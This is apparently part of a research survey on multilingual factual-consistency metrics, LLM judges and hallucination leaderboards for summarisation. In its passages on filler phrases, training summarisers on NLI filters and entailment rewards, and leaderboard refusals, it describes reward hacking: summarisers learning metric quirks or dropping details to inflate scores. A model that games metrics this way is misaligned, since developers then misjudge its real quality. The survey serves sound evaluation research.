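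*When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that combining information from several languages improved a judge's accuracy and consistency, while taking a vote over repeated answers in one language worked about as well as asking once. This suggests that random variation in a judge's answers is probably not the main cause of its inconsistency.

### When several judges are compared

One way to check whether a judge is biased towards a language is to compare it with other judges. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open models rate human-written references from 1 to 5, using criteria that included attribution. On summarisation, the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance in scores, and language explained 3.2%. Readers therefore can't learn much from a score of 4 unless they know which judge gave it.

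Language accounts for 3.2% of the variance in individual scores, which corresponds to differences between languages of about 18% of a standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.032} \approx 0.18$), so the 3.2% doesn't show that average scores are comparable between languages. The figure also combines all four judges, whose biases could cancel out. The references were different texts in each language, so real differences in quality could hide a bias.

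In the same study, translating the instructions changed the scores of identical texts. When the prompt was in the language of the text instead of English, Gemma 3's average score rose by 0.83 points and Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. In Yoruba, the largest drop was 2.16 points on the five-point scale. Comparing languages therefore requires the same prompt and the same judge, and even the same English prompt may not affect every language equally.

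Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, found even larger shifts when judges scored the same computer programs, written by AI agents, with prompts in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's scores were on average 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. They propose a correction that needs no human labels. The part of a judge's scores that is specific to one language is

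$$d = m - m_{\text{judge}} - m_{\text{language}} + m_{\text{all}}$$

where $m$ is the judge's average score in that language, $m_{\text{judge}}$ is its average over all languages, $m_{\text{language}}$ is the average of all judges in that language, and $m_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all judges and languages. Subtracting $d$ from the judge's scores in that language removes it. Suppose one metric averages 0.70 in German and 0.50 in Swahili, while another averages 0.60 in both. For the first metric in German, $d$ is 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.65 + 0.60, or 0.05. After the correction, both metrics average 0.65 in German and 0.55 in Swahili.

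Both metrics now score Swahili 0.10 lower, but this doesn't show whether the Swahili summaries are worse or both metrics score them too low. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shift shared by all judges takes something outside the method, such as human labels. Shared shifts are plausible because many metrics start from similar models and learn from mostly English data, so agreement between metrics is weak evidence about how languages compare.

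### Putting ratings on one scale

Human labels solve this only if they are themselves comparable across languages. Fu and Liu assume that people judge parallel texts the same way in every language, but research on machine translation gives reason to doubt this. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) report that evaluators applied widely different standards, even after training. They used a shared set of anchor items to correct for these differences.

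Every evaluator knew English, so all of them rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained a machine translation and a human reference, and the evaluators rated how similar the two were in meaning from 1 to 5. Earlier evaluations had established a consensus score for the set. If a group averages 3.2 on the set and the consensus is 3.0, the group is too lenient, so the researchers subtract 0.2 from its scores for its own language.

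The adjustment changed the order of the languages. For translation into English, Hindi had the highest raw score, 4.94, and Portuguese came fifth with 4.61. Afterwards, Portuguese was second with 4.65 and Hindi third with 4.64. Licht and colleagues find the new order more plausible because Portuguese is closer to English and had nearly seven times as much training data. The correlation with BLEU scores also rose, from 0.80 to 0.85. Both checks favour the adjusted scores, though neither is conclusive, because expectations can be wrong and BLEU is a crude measure. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a much larger translation project, also used anchor items to compare language pairs.

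The same method would suit attribution ratings, because the raters in mFACE and SEAHORSE all knew English and could have rated a few hundred shared English articles and summaries. For yes/no answers, the adjustment works better on log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the result stays between 0 and 1. If a group accepts 40% of the shared English summaries and the consensus is 60%, the shift is 0.81, and a rate of 30% in the group's own language becomes 49%. This assumes that people are as strict in English as in their first language, which researchers could check by having bilingual raters judge translated texts.

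Licht and colleagues also tried using human translations as the anchor, assuming these are equally good in every language. This would not work for summaries, because reference summaries often contain claims that the source text doesn't support, and this may be more common in some languages than in others.

### Calibrating the metric

A metric is calibrated if its scores match how often summaries are consistent, so that 80% of summaries with a score of 0.8 are consistent. If a metric were calibrated in every language, its scores would mean the same thing in each. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, tested calibration on XNLI with two older models that had learned the task from English pairs. For XLM-R, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.3 percentage points in English, 13.3 on average in the other languages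 and 19.1 in Swahili. The gap was larger for languages with less text in the model's pretraining data and for those whose grammar is less like English grammar.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw numbers by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 give an entailment score of 0.67 without scaling and 0.51 with $T = 2$. Choosing $T$ on English data alone cut XLM-R's average gap in the other languages from 13.3 to 6.7 points. Choosing it separately for each language, with at most 2,500 labelled examples, cut the gap to 5.4.

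Temperature scaling makes a model less confident, but it can't correct a bias towards "yes". In a metric with two labels, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67 when $T = 2$, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Every score remains on the same side of 0.5, so the share of Japanese summaries that pass wouldn't change at all. Moving it takes an offset $a$ for each language $\ell$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a_\ell + \frac{1}{T_\ell}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

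This leaves the ranking within a language unchanged and has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. Estimating $a_\ell$ takes rated summaries in that language, so the corrected scores depend on how strict the raters were. If the Japanese raters in mFACE were too strict, a metric fitted to their ratings will be too strict as well. A metric trained on ratings from several languages has the same problem, since it can learn a different standard from each group of raters. Anchor items would therefore be needed to put the ratings on one scale before anyone fits a metric to them.

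### Comparing systems within each language

Many uses of these metrics don't require scores to be comparable across languages. For example, a developer can check whether a new summariser is better than the old one by comparing the two within each language, where a constant bias in the metric or the raters largely cancels out.

The mFACE results support this. The best summariser trained on NLI-filtered data produced a higher share of entailed summaries than the plain summariser in all 45 languages, and a higher share that raters accepted in 42 of them. Across languages, the improvements on the two measures correlate at about 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the levels themselves. In Japanese, where the two measures differ most in level, the NLI figure rose from 76.8% to 81.3% and the human figure from 11% to 19%.

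The sizes of such improvements are still hard to compare between languages. A figure near 80% has less room to rise than one at 55%, and filtering with the NLI model may have inflated the NLI figures more in some languages than in others.

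## What the scores respond to besides consistency

A metric learns to use whatever features of a text helped it predict labels in training. Some of these features, such as the share of a summary's words that come from its article, often correlate with consistency but are not the same thing. Ramprasad and Wallace tested how much six metrics depend on such features in English. The six were SummaC-Conv; AlignScore; MiniCheck; QuestEval, which generates and answers questions about the texts; UniEval, a model trained to answer yes/no questions about a text's quality; and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency.

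### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace began by training a small classifier on surface features alone. It sees how many word pairs a summary shares with the source, how many of its names appear there, how similar the sentences look to the language model BERT, how much of the wording is new and how much shorter the summary is. The classifier learned to predict human consistency labels on some datasets, and then sorted the summaries of other datasets into three groups:

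- easy, if it predicted the label correctly and with confidence
- medium, if the prediction was among the least confident fifth
- hard, if it was confident and wrong

All six metrics had their highest ROC AUC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the rest. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini dropped less, but they also did poorly on the hard group.

The hard group contains summaries whose wording is misleading, such as a faithful paraphrase with few words from the article, or a nearly verbatim copy with one wrong name. A metric that relies on overlap will fail on both. The group also contains mislabelled summaries, because a classifier that judges them correctly is counted as wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, as *TRUE* found in a random sample, and that the classifier finds the correct answer 75% of the time, independently of the labelling errors. Ignoring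 the medium group, the classifier contradicts the label on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%, of the summaries, and these form the hard group. The label is wrong for a quarter of them, but for under 4% of the easy summaries, where the classifier and label agree. Even a perfect metric would then match 96% of the easy labels and only 75% of the hard ones.

A drop in a metric's performance from easy to hard summaries doesn't prove that the metric relies on surface features. Differences between metrics are better evidence, because wrong labels lower the measured performance of all the metrics on the same summaries.

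### Rewording a summary and correcting it

A more direct test is to edit a summary and check whether the score responds as it should. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. These rewrites should score about the same as the originals.

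Correcting errors in the summaries barely changed QuestEval's scores and did not raise SummaC-Conv's, although harmless rewording did change SummaC-Conv's scores. UniEval and AlignScore were also very sensitive to rewording. Negation was a particular problem for MiniCheck and UniEval, and edits that introduced it often lowered the score. In one such edit, a summary saying that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was changed to say that the author "did not realize" it was on a different day. GPT-4o-mini was the only metric whose scores reliably rose after corrections and changed little after other edits.

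The comparison is a little unfair to metrics that average over sentences. A correction may change one sentence in five, so raising that sentence's score from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the average by only 0.16, while a paraphrase can shift the scores of all five. The rewriting model may also have introduced real errors that Ramprasad and Wallace missed, because they checked only a sample of its output. Neither point explains why a metric's score would not rise at all after a correction.

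Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the article to an inconsistent summary. For most of the metrics, this raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Averaging sentence scores makes this unavoidable. For example, a one-sentence summary that scores 0.3 rises to about 0.65 when a copied sentence that scores 0.99 is added. The increase is correct if the score represents the share of supported sentences, but not if it represents attribution, because the error is still there.

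Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, made most of the same edits to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. Scores from the larger MiniCheck model hardly changed except when an edit introduced negation. AlignScore was much less stable on the court judgments, where paraphrasing, negation and further shortening all lowered its scores substantially.

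They also varied how much of the source the metrics could see. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most similar source sentences and passes them to the metric, with or without the sentences on either side. These are the average scores for the same summaries of court judgments:

| Metric | No neighbouring sentences | One on each side | Two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
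| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

AlignScore's average crosses 0.5 once its input includes one neighbour on each side, although neither the summaries nor the judgments have changed. Two studies that use the same metric with different settings can therefore report quite different levels of consistency for the same summaries. More context should help with claims that draw on several sentences, but Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels to show which setting is most accurate.

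### Filler that raises a score

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested short phrases with no factual content. SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored one such phrase, on its own, over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. The increase was often larger than the gain from replacing a small or older summariser with a model like GPT-4. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the scores hardly changed.

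Averaging explains part of this too. In one example, UniEval gave a summary 0.48, the filler 0.99 and the two together 0.74, which is about the average. But in another, AlignScore gave the summary 0.33, the filler 0.93 and the two together 0.76, which is above the average of 0.63. Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

The way the metrics treat such phrases matters more in public rankings, where developers have a reason to look for wording that scores well, and in training, where a model can learn such wording without anyone intending it to. It matters less to a developer checking the output of a fixed summariser, because ordinary summaries arguably don't contain these phrases and the metrics never had to learn how to treat them. A language model that habitually opens with a remark about the document might also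 score a few points higher than one that gets straight to the subject.

### When the source contradicts what a judge knows

GPT-4o-mini's weakness is its own knowledge. To measure it, Ramprasad and Wallace used claims from Wikipedia, along with false versions of the claims and altered articles that support the false versions. The judge scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each kind of article:

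| Article | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | true | false | 0.2% of cases |
| Altered | false | true | 3.1% of cases |

The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries was also much smaller with altered articles. A judge that relied only on the article would do equally well on both rows.

Neither percentage measures how well the model judges from reading alone, because its prior knowledge can affect both. That knowledge agrees with the text of a real article, which can hide careless reading, but conflicts with the text of an altered one. For a subject the model knows nothing about, 0.2% is therefore probably too low an estimate and 3.1% too high.

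The error rate was only 3%, so the article decided the ranking in nearly all cases. But the test used short claims with a clear conflict, and a smaller gap between scores matters to anyone who applies a threshold, even if the ranking stays the same. News is also difficult because a report that a minister has resigned contradicts what a model learned when the minister was in office. The judge may then give a high score to a summary that names the old minister.

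### Copying and leaving things out

The simplest way for a summary to be consistent with an article is to copy from it. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a question-answering metric, reports that summarisers that copy sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as summaries move further from the article's wording. It calls this a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness.

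Copying from the article makes summaries worse in other ways, as the *SEAHORSE* ratings of PaLM showed. When given a single example, PaLM often copied the start of the article. It did slightly better on attribution than the fine-tuned version but much worse on main ideas. Raters judged 47% of its summaries concise, against 56% for the fine-tuned version, and its median summary was about 30% longer.

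A metric is right to give a copied sentence a high score, because the article supports it. If a new summariser scores higher than the old one, it may therefore have learned to write more accurately, or only to copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by plotting how faithful summaries are at different levels of copying, then comparing each system with the point on the curve with the same amount of copying. Several recent methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat this control, so much of their apparent progress may have come from copying. Ladhak and colleagues also trained a selector that chooses a summary for each article. Its choices copied less than the baseline's summaries, but people rated them as more faithful.

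Leaving out details also raises consistency scores. "The council made a decision about a library" is fully supported by an article about a library closure, and no consistency metric will penalise it for omitting the closure. A summariser that mentions fewer details will therefore score higher even if its comprehension of the article is no better. This is harmless as long as nobody rewards summarisers directly for the score.

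### Training only on pairs that a metric accepts

Developers often use metrics to choose training data, pick the best version of a model or train the model itself. Gehrmann connects this use with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A model developed this way may learn the metric's quirks instead of the quality the metric is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

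The mFACE project is a good test case because it has human ratings as well as scores. Aharoni and colleagues trained three versions of mT5-XXL to summarise BBC articles in 45 languages. The plain version learned from all the article-summary pairs in XL-Sum. The filtered version learned only from pairs whose summaries scored above 0.5 for entailment on their NLI model, which left an average of 41% of each language's data. The controlled version learned from all the pairs, but each article was preceded by a marker showing whether the NLI model had accepted the summary. It always received the "accepted" marker when generating new summaries.

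They saved each model at many points during training and chose one version by ROUGE and another by NLI score. The table shows averages over the 45 languages. "NLI" is the share of summaries that the NLI model accepts, and length is relative to the reference summary.

| Training | Chosen by | NLI | Attributable (people) | Good overall (people) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ROUGE | 64.3% | 44% | 37% | 0.93 |
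| Plain | NLI | 67.8% | 47% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2% | 46% | 39% | 0.89 |
| Filtered | NLI | 76.5% | 52% | 45% | 0.87 |
| Controlled | ROUGE | 72.2% | 49% | 41% | 1.00 |
| Controlled | NLI | 71.4% | 47% | 40% | 0.81 |

The NLI figure is 12.2 points higher for the filtered model chosen by NLI than for the plain model chosen by ROUGE, while the human figure is 8 points higher. The NLI figure is inflated because the same NLI model filtered the data, chose the version and graded the result. Suppose it tends to accept invented job titles. The filter then keeps training summaries that contain them, the summariser learns to write them, and the NLI model accepts them again. If it also tends to reject a certain kind of correct paraphrase, the filter removes summaries that use it and the summariser stops producing it. Both effects raise the score without making the summaries more consistent.

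A short calculation shows that something of this sort must have happened. Let $c$ be the share of summaries that people find attributable, and suppose the NLI model passes a share $t$ of these and a share $f$ of the others. Its overall pass rate is

$$tc + f(1-c)$$

Let $c$ be the share of summaries that people judge attributable, $t$ the share of those that pass the NLI model's check, and $f$ the share of the other summaries that pass. If $c$ rises by 8 points while $t$ and $f$ stay the same, the pass rate rises by $(t-f) \times 8$ points, which can't be more than 8. The actual rise was 12.2 points. If $t$ is assumed to be 0.9, the plain model's figures imply that $f$ is 0.44 and the expected rise is 3.7 points. The rest must come from summaries that suit the NLI model better without people judging them more attributable.

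The human ratings also show that part of the gain is real. The raters judged each summary against its article and had no part in the filtering, so the NLI model's quirks could not raise their figures directly. With 4,500 summaries per system, an 8-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The model also did not achieve the rise mainly by writing less. If claims fail independently and their number is proportional to length, shortening summaries from 0.93 to 0.87 of the reference length would raise attribution from 44% to $0.44^{0.87/0.93}$, or about 46%, which accounts for 2 of the 8 points. The share of summaries that people found good overall also rose by 8 points.

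It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing the bad pairs. Training on the same number of pairs chosen at random, bad ones included, raised the NLI figure to 69.6%, over 5 points above the plain model, though people didn't rate those summaries. Choosing the plain model's version by NLI instead of ROUGE raised human attribution by 3 points, and that version had trained for 3,600 steps instead of 15,000. Both results suggest that long training on BBC openings teaches a summariser to add unsupported details, so that stopping early or using less data helps even without a filter. When the versions of the plain and filtered models are both chosen by NLI score, filtering adds 5 points of human attribution, which is perhaps the fairest estimate of its effect.

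Two models with the same NLI score can differ in human ratings and summary length. When chosen by ROUGE, the controlled model has the same NLI score as the filtered model, but people judged 49% of its summaries attributable, compared with 46% for the filtered model, and its summaries were longer.

### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, went further and trained a summariser to maximise an entailment score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward and becomes more likely to produce outputs with high rewards. The reward here comes from T5-11B trained on ANLI, the strongest NLI model in *TRUE*. For a summary of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the total reward is

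$$R = (1-\alpha)\log p_e - \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi(y_n)}{\pi_0(y_n)}$$

where $p_e$ is the entailment score of the whole summary, $\pi(y_n)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $n$, and $\pi_0(y_n)$ is the probability that the original summariser gives to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original, which already knew how to write a relevant summary. Without it, the model could settle on some trivial sentence that any article entails.

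The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between $p_e$ and drift (the sum in the formula). Raising $p_e$ from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to its logarithm. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weighted increase is 1.98, which offsets a drift of about 20. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same rise in $p_e$ offsets a drift of only about 9. Roit and colleagues trained one model with each weight and varied how randomly the models chose words.

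They tested on XSum, with three raters for each of 100 articles. The table also includes a model trained only on pairs that the NLI model accepts, as in mFACE.

| Summariser | NLI | Attributable (people) | Main point (people) | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 75% | 31% | 61% | 20.7 |
| Reward, strong penalty | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 |
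| Reward, weak penalty | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 |

Reinforcement learning with the weak penalty doubled the share of attributable summaries, a much larger gain than filtering achieved. It also raised the Q² score from 41 to 55. The model didn't achieve these gains by copying long passages. The share of its words that appear in the article rose only from 69% to 75%, and the average copied stretch stayed short.

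Shorter summaries account for part of the gain. By the same calculation as for mFACE, cutting the length from 21.7 to 17.7 words would raise attribution from 27% to about 35%, which is 7 or 8 of the 29 points. Roit and colleagues also looked at 60 of the strong-penalty model's summaries whose NLI verdict had changed during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". These changes make a summary less likely to be wrong but also less informative. They mostly keep the main point, which fits the raters' answers.

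The summariser with 220 million parameters did worse than the one with 11 billion. It learned to get high scores from the NLI model by writing summaries half as long as the references.

The reward made the summaries much better, but the NLI model could hardly detect the errors that remained. The model accepted 64% of the original summariser's summaries, while people accepted 27%. Even if it accepted every summary that people did, it also accepted at least half of those they rejected. After training with the weak penalty, the model accepted 95% and people accepted 57%, so it accepted at least 88% of the summaries that people rejected, or (95 − 57)/43. A developer who saw only the 95% would have believed that the problem was nearly solved, when people still rejected 43% of the summaries.

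Most of the remaining errors were small additions. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and the error in 28 of these was a name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article doesn't give his job. The NLI model accepted most of these summaries, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it uses world knowledge, as GPT-4o-mini did with the Wikipedia articles.

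People can also miss errors, and Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning may produce mistakes that are harder for them to spot. Some of the gain in human ratings could therefore be illusory too. Missed errors are unlikely to explain a doubling, though, because each summary is a single sentence, which a careful rater can check word by word.

### Checking a summary while the model writes it

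A metric can also guide a trained model's output without retraining it. This is difficult because NLI models score complete sentences, while a language model generates one token at a time. An older method generates a provisional completion of the summary for each candidate token and scores the result, which is slow and can penalise a good token for a later error.

*PrefixNLI*, by Harary and colleagues, scores the unfinished text directly. It counts the beginning of a summary as entailed if some sensible continuation would make the whole text entailed. Suppose a model has written "Former goalkeeper" and is about to add "Jeremy", when the article is about a goalkeeper called Nicky. No continuation can repair "Jeremy", so the text should fail at that point. For each likely next token, the entailment model computes a score $p$. If $p$ is below 0.5, the method changes the token's raw number $\ell$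 to

$$\ell + \lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, this divides the token's weight by nine relative to tokens without a penalty. Tokens that score above 0.5 keep their original weight, so the method discourages unsupported words but never pushes the model towards especially safe ones.

Harary and colleagues tested this with Llama models of three sizes. The larger MiniCheck model then measured the share of sentences that the article supports:

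| Summariser | XSum, plain | XSum, guided | CNN/DailyMail, plain | CNN/DailyMail, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% |

On XSum, the guided model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperforms the plain one with 8 billion. Guidance makes writing 1.4 to 2.9 times slower, depending on the model. The older method takes about 26 times as long as the guided one.

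Different models guide and grade the summaries, which makes these figures more trustworthy than mFACE's NLI scores. But the figures still come from a metric rather than from people, and the two models could make the same errors. GPT-4.1, as a second judge, also rated the guided summaries higher on XSum at all three model sizes. On CNN/DailyMail, its average rating for the two larger models rose by only 0.05 and 0.03, little more than the measurement uncertainty, although their MiniCheck scores rose by 5.7 and 2.9 points. Fluency and overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed.

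The guide makes many mistakes. Harary and colleagues examined 30 unsupported beginnings that it had accepted, and traced ten of these mistakes to shallow cues such as matching words. A summariser that follows such a guide will still make errors that resemble the article's text.

### Requiring two metrics to agree

If metrics have different weaknesses, exploiting two at once should be harder for a summariser than exploiting one. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two nearly identical summaries of each article. They scored both with SummaC-Conv and a sentence-similarity metric, discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs that the metrics ranked differently, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary in the rest.

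The results were graded with AlignScore, which was not used in training. Some models got worse when only one metric was used to choose the winners. On BBC articles, GPT-J, an older language model, fell from 59.7 to 54.1 with SummaC-Conv alone, but rose to 70.9 when both metrics had to agree. Requiring both to agree improved all four models tested, although Llama 3.2 gained only 2.6 points on the same articles because it started at 86.1.

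Ye and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to judge which summaries were better overall, including how informative and readable they were. On two datasets with four models each, it chose the summaries from before this training in seven of the eight comparisons. Its explanations were mostly about detail, because the trained models had left out things that they might get wrong.

This is the drawback one would expect from rewarding consistency alone, but the judge model's ratings may exaggerate it. Gehrmann lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of models that rate text, and raters in the study by Roit and colleagues found the main point more often after training, even though the summaries were shorter. The two studies used different models and rewards, so their results don't establish how much useful content a summariser loses. Measuring that loss would require human ratings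 of both main ideas and attribution, for summaries of the same texts produced before and after training.

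## Estimating hallucination rates in language model outputs

Many published hallucination rates come from running a consistency metric over a model's outputs and counting how many score below a threshold. Token-level detectors instead label each token as supported or unsupported, and the rate is the share of unsupported tokens. In both cases, the detector's mistakes carry into the estimated rate, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

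### How a detector's errors distort a rate

A detector's hit rate is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. Together with the true rate, they determine what the detector reports:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{hit rate} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Suppose that a model hallucinates in 20% of its outputs in each of two languages, but the detector works better in the first:

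| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hallucinations flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 90% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| Second language | 70% | 20% | 14% | 16% | 30% |

The model appears to hallucinate more in the second language, although the detector finds fewer real hallucinations there and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

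$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The estimated hallucination rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20 for the first language and (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20 for the second. Epidemiologists make the same adjustment when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

False alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate as models improve. If the true rate in the first language fell tenfold, to 2%, the detector would still report 11.6%, of which 9.8 points would be false alarms. The reported rate would have fallen by just over half.

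The formula also implies that a detector's false-alarm rate can't exceed the hallucination rate it reports, as long as it flags hallucinated outputs more often than clean ones. If it reports 3%, it flagged at most 3% of the clean outputs, though it may have missed many hallucinations.

The correction needs human labels in every language, for hallucinated outputs (to measure hits) and for clean ones (to measure false alarms). Both sets should come from the same task and models as the outputs being assessed, because a detector that catches crude errors may miss subtle ones. The correction also uses labels inefficiently. In the second language, 50 labelled outputs of each kind would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 9 points, mostly because of uncertainty about false alarms. If raters instead judged 100 randomly chosen outputs and no detector was used, the standard error would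 be 4 points. The correction is therefore useful mainly when one set of labels can serve many models, which requires the detector to make errors at similar rates on all of them.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark that tests whether a model's long answers are supported by a supplied document. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as answering a question or writing a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%.

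*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same examples but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each assess whether an answer is grounded, that is, whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A model's score is the average share of answers that the judges accept, after a deduction for answers that don't properly address the request. The deduction penalises vague answers, such as a reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges when the user asked for its main advantages and disadvantages.

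In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the results still show how much a score depends on its judges.

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had rated, 252 of them as grounded. The published precision and recall imply the following error rates for the judges in each version:

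| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 29% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded answers, but they also reject more good ones. People rejected 21% of the 320 answers, compared with an average of 14% for the three old judges and 30% for the two new ones. The leading score's fall from 83.6% to 74.2% between versions is therefore not evidence that models got worse.

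If these error rates held for every model, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, because the new judges reject 22% of grounded answers on average. Correcting for the errors would put the true rate of ungrounded answers at about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for GPT-5, a gap of 13 points, though their scores differ by less than 5. But the same correction gives o3 a rate of 116%, which is impossible. Either o3 lost many points for answers that didn't address the request, or the judges' error rates on its answers were different. The 320 answers are too few, and too unlike some models' outputs, to support a correction for each model. The published margins of about two points account only for the choice of examples, not for the judges' errors.

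The two judges also graded their own answers, and both ranked in the top three. Using judges from two companies limits the bias from self-grading but does not remove it. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle holds the private examples, runs the tests and hosts the ranking, but Google also owns Kaggle.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has published a ranking of language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries since 2023. It scores each pair of article and summary from 0 to 1 with its own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), and counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.

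The current version dates from late 2025, after the best models had reached similarly high scores on the old one. It has over 7,700 unpublished articles instead of 1,000. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. Models are prompted to use only the passage and not to infer anything. This is stricter than the attribution test for human raters, who can accept what a reader can infer.

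At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Surprisingly, a small, cheap model did better than much stronger ones, perhaps partly because its summaries were short and stayed close to the article. Vectara publishes average summary lengths alongside the rates, but unlike FACTS Grounding, it does not penalise summaries for omitting important information.

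Refusals don't count towards the rate either. If a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but declines to summarise five of those 10, its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 out of 95). Its answer rate of 95% is still high enough for inclusion in the launch chart of the top 25 models.

The larger dataset, which Vectara argues makes the results highly reliable, reduces sampling error but not HHEM's own mistakes. With 7,700 articles, the sampling error on a rate of 13.6% is only about 0.4 points, but the launch post doesn't report how often HHEM agrees with people on the new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% shows that HHEM rarely raised false alarms on that model's summaries. Missed hallucinations are the larger concern. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a web table of benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall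 on answers based on supplied documents, meaning that it raised no false alarms but missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations. If HHEM performed the same way on the leaderboard, a reported 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12%. The table doesn't identify the detector's version, so this only indicates how large the error could be.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company's researchers, Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describe limitations in current detectors and propose FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses human annotations of hallucinations.

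Vectara has a commercial interest in the ranking. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of the post announcing the new results. In August 2025, its *Hallucination Leaderboard* also listed the company's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, near the top, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but outsiders can't fully check them while the articles are private.

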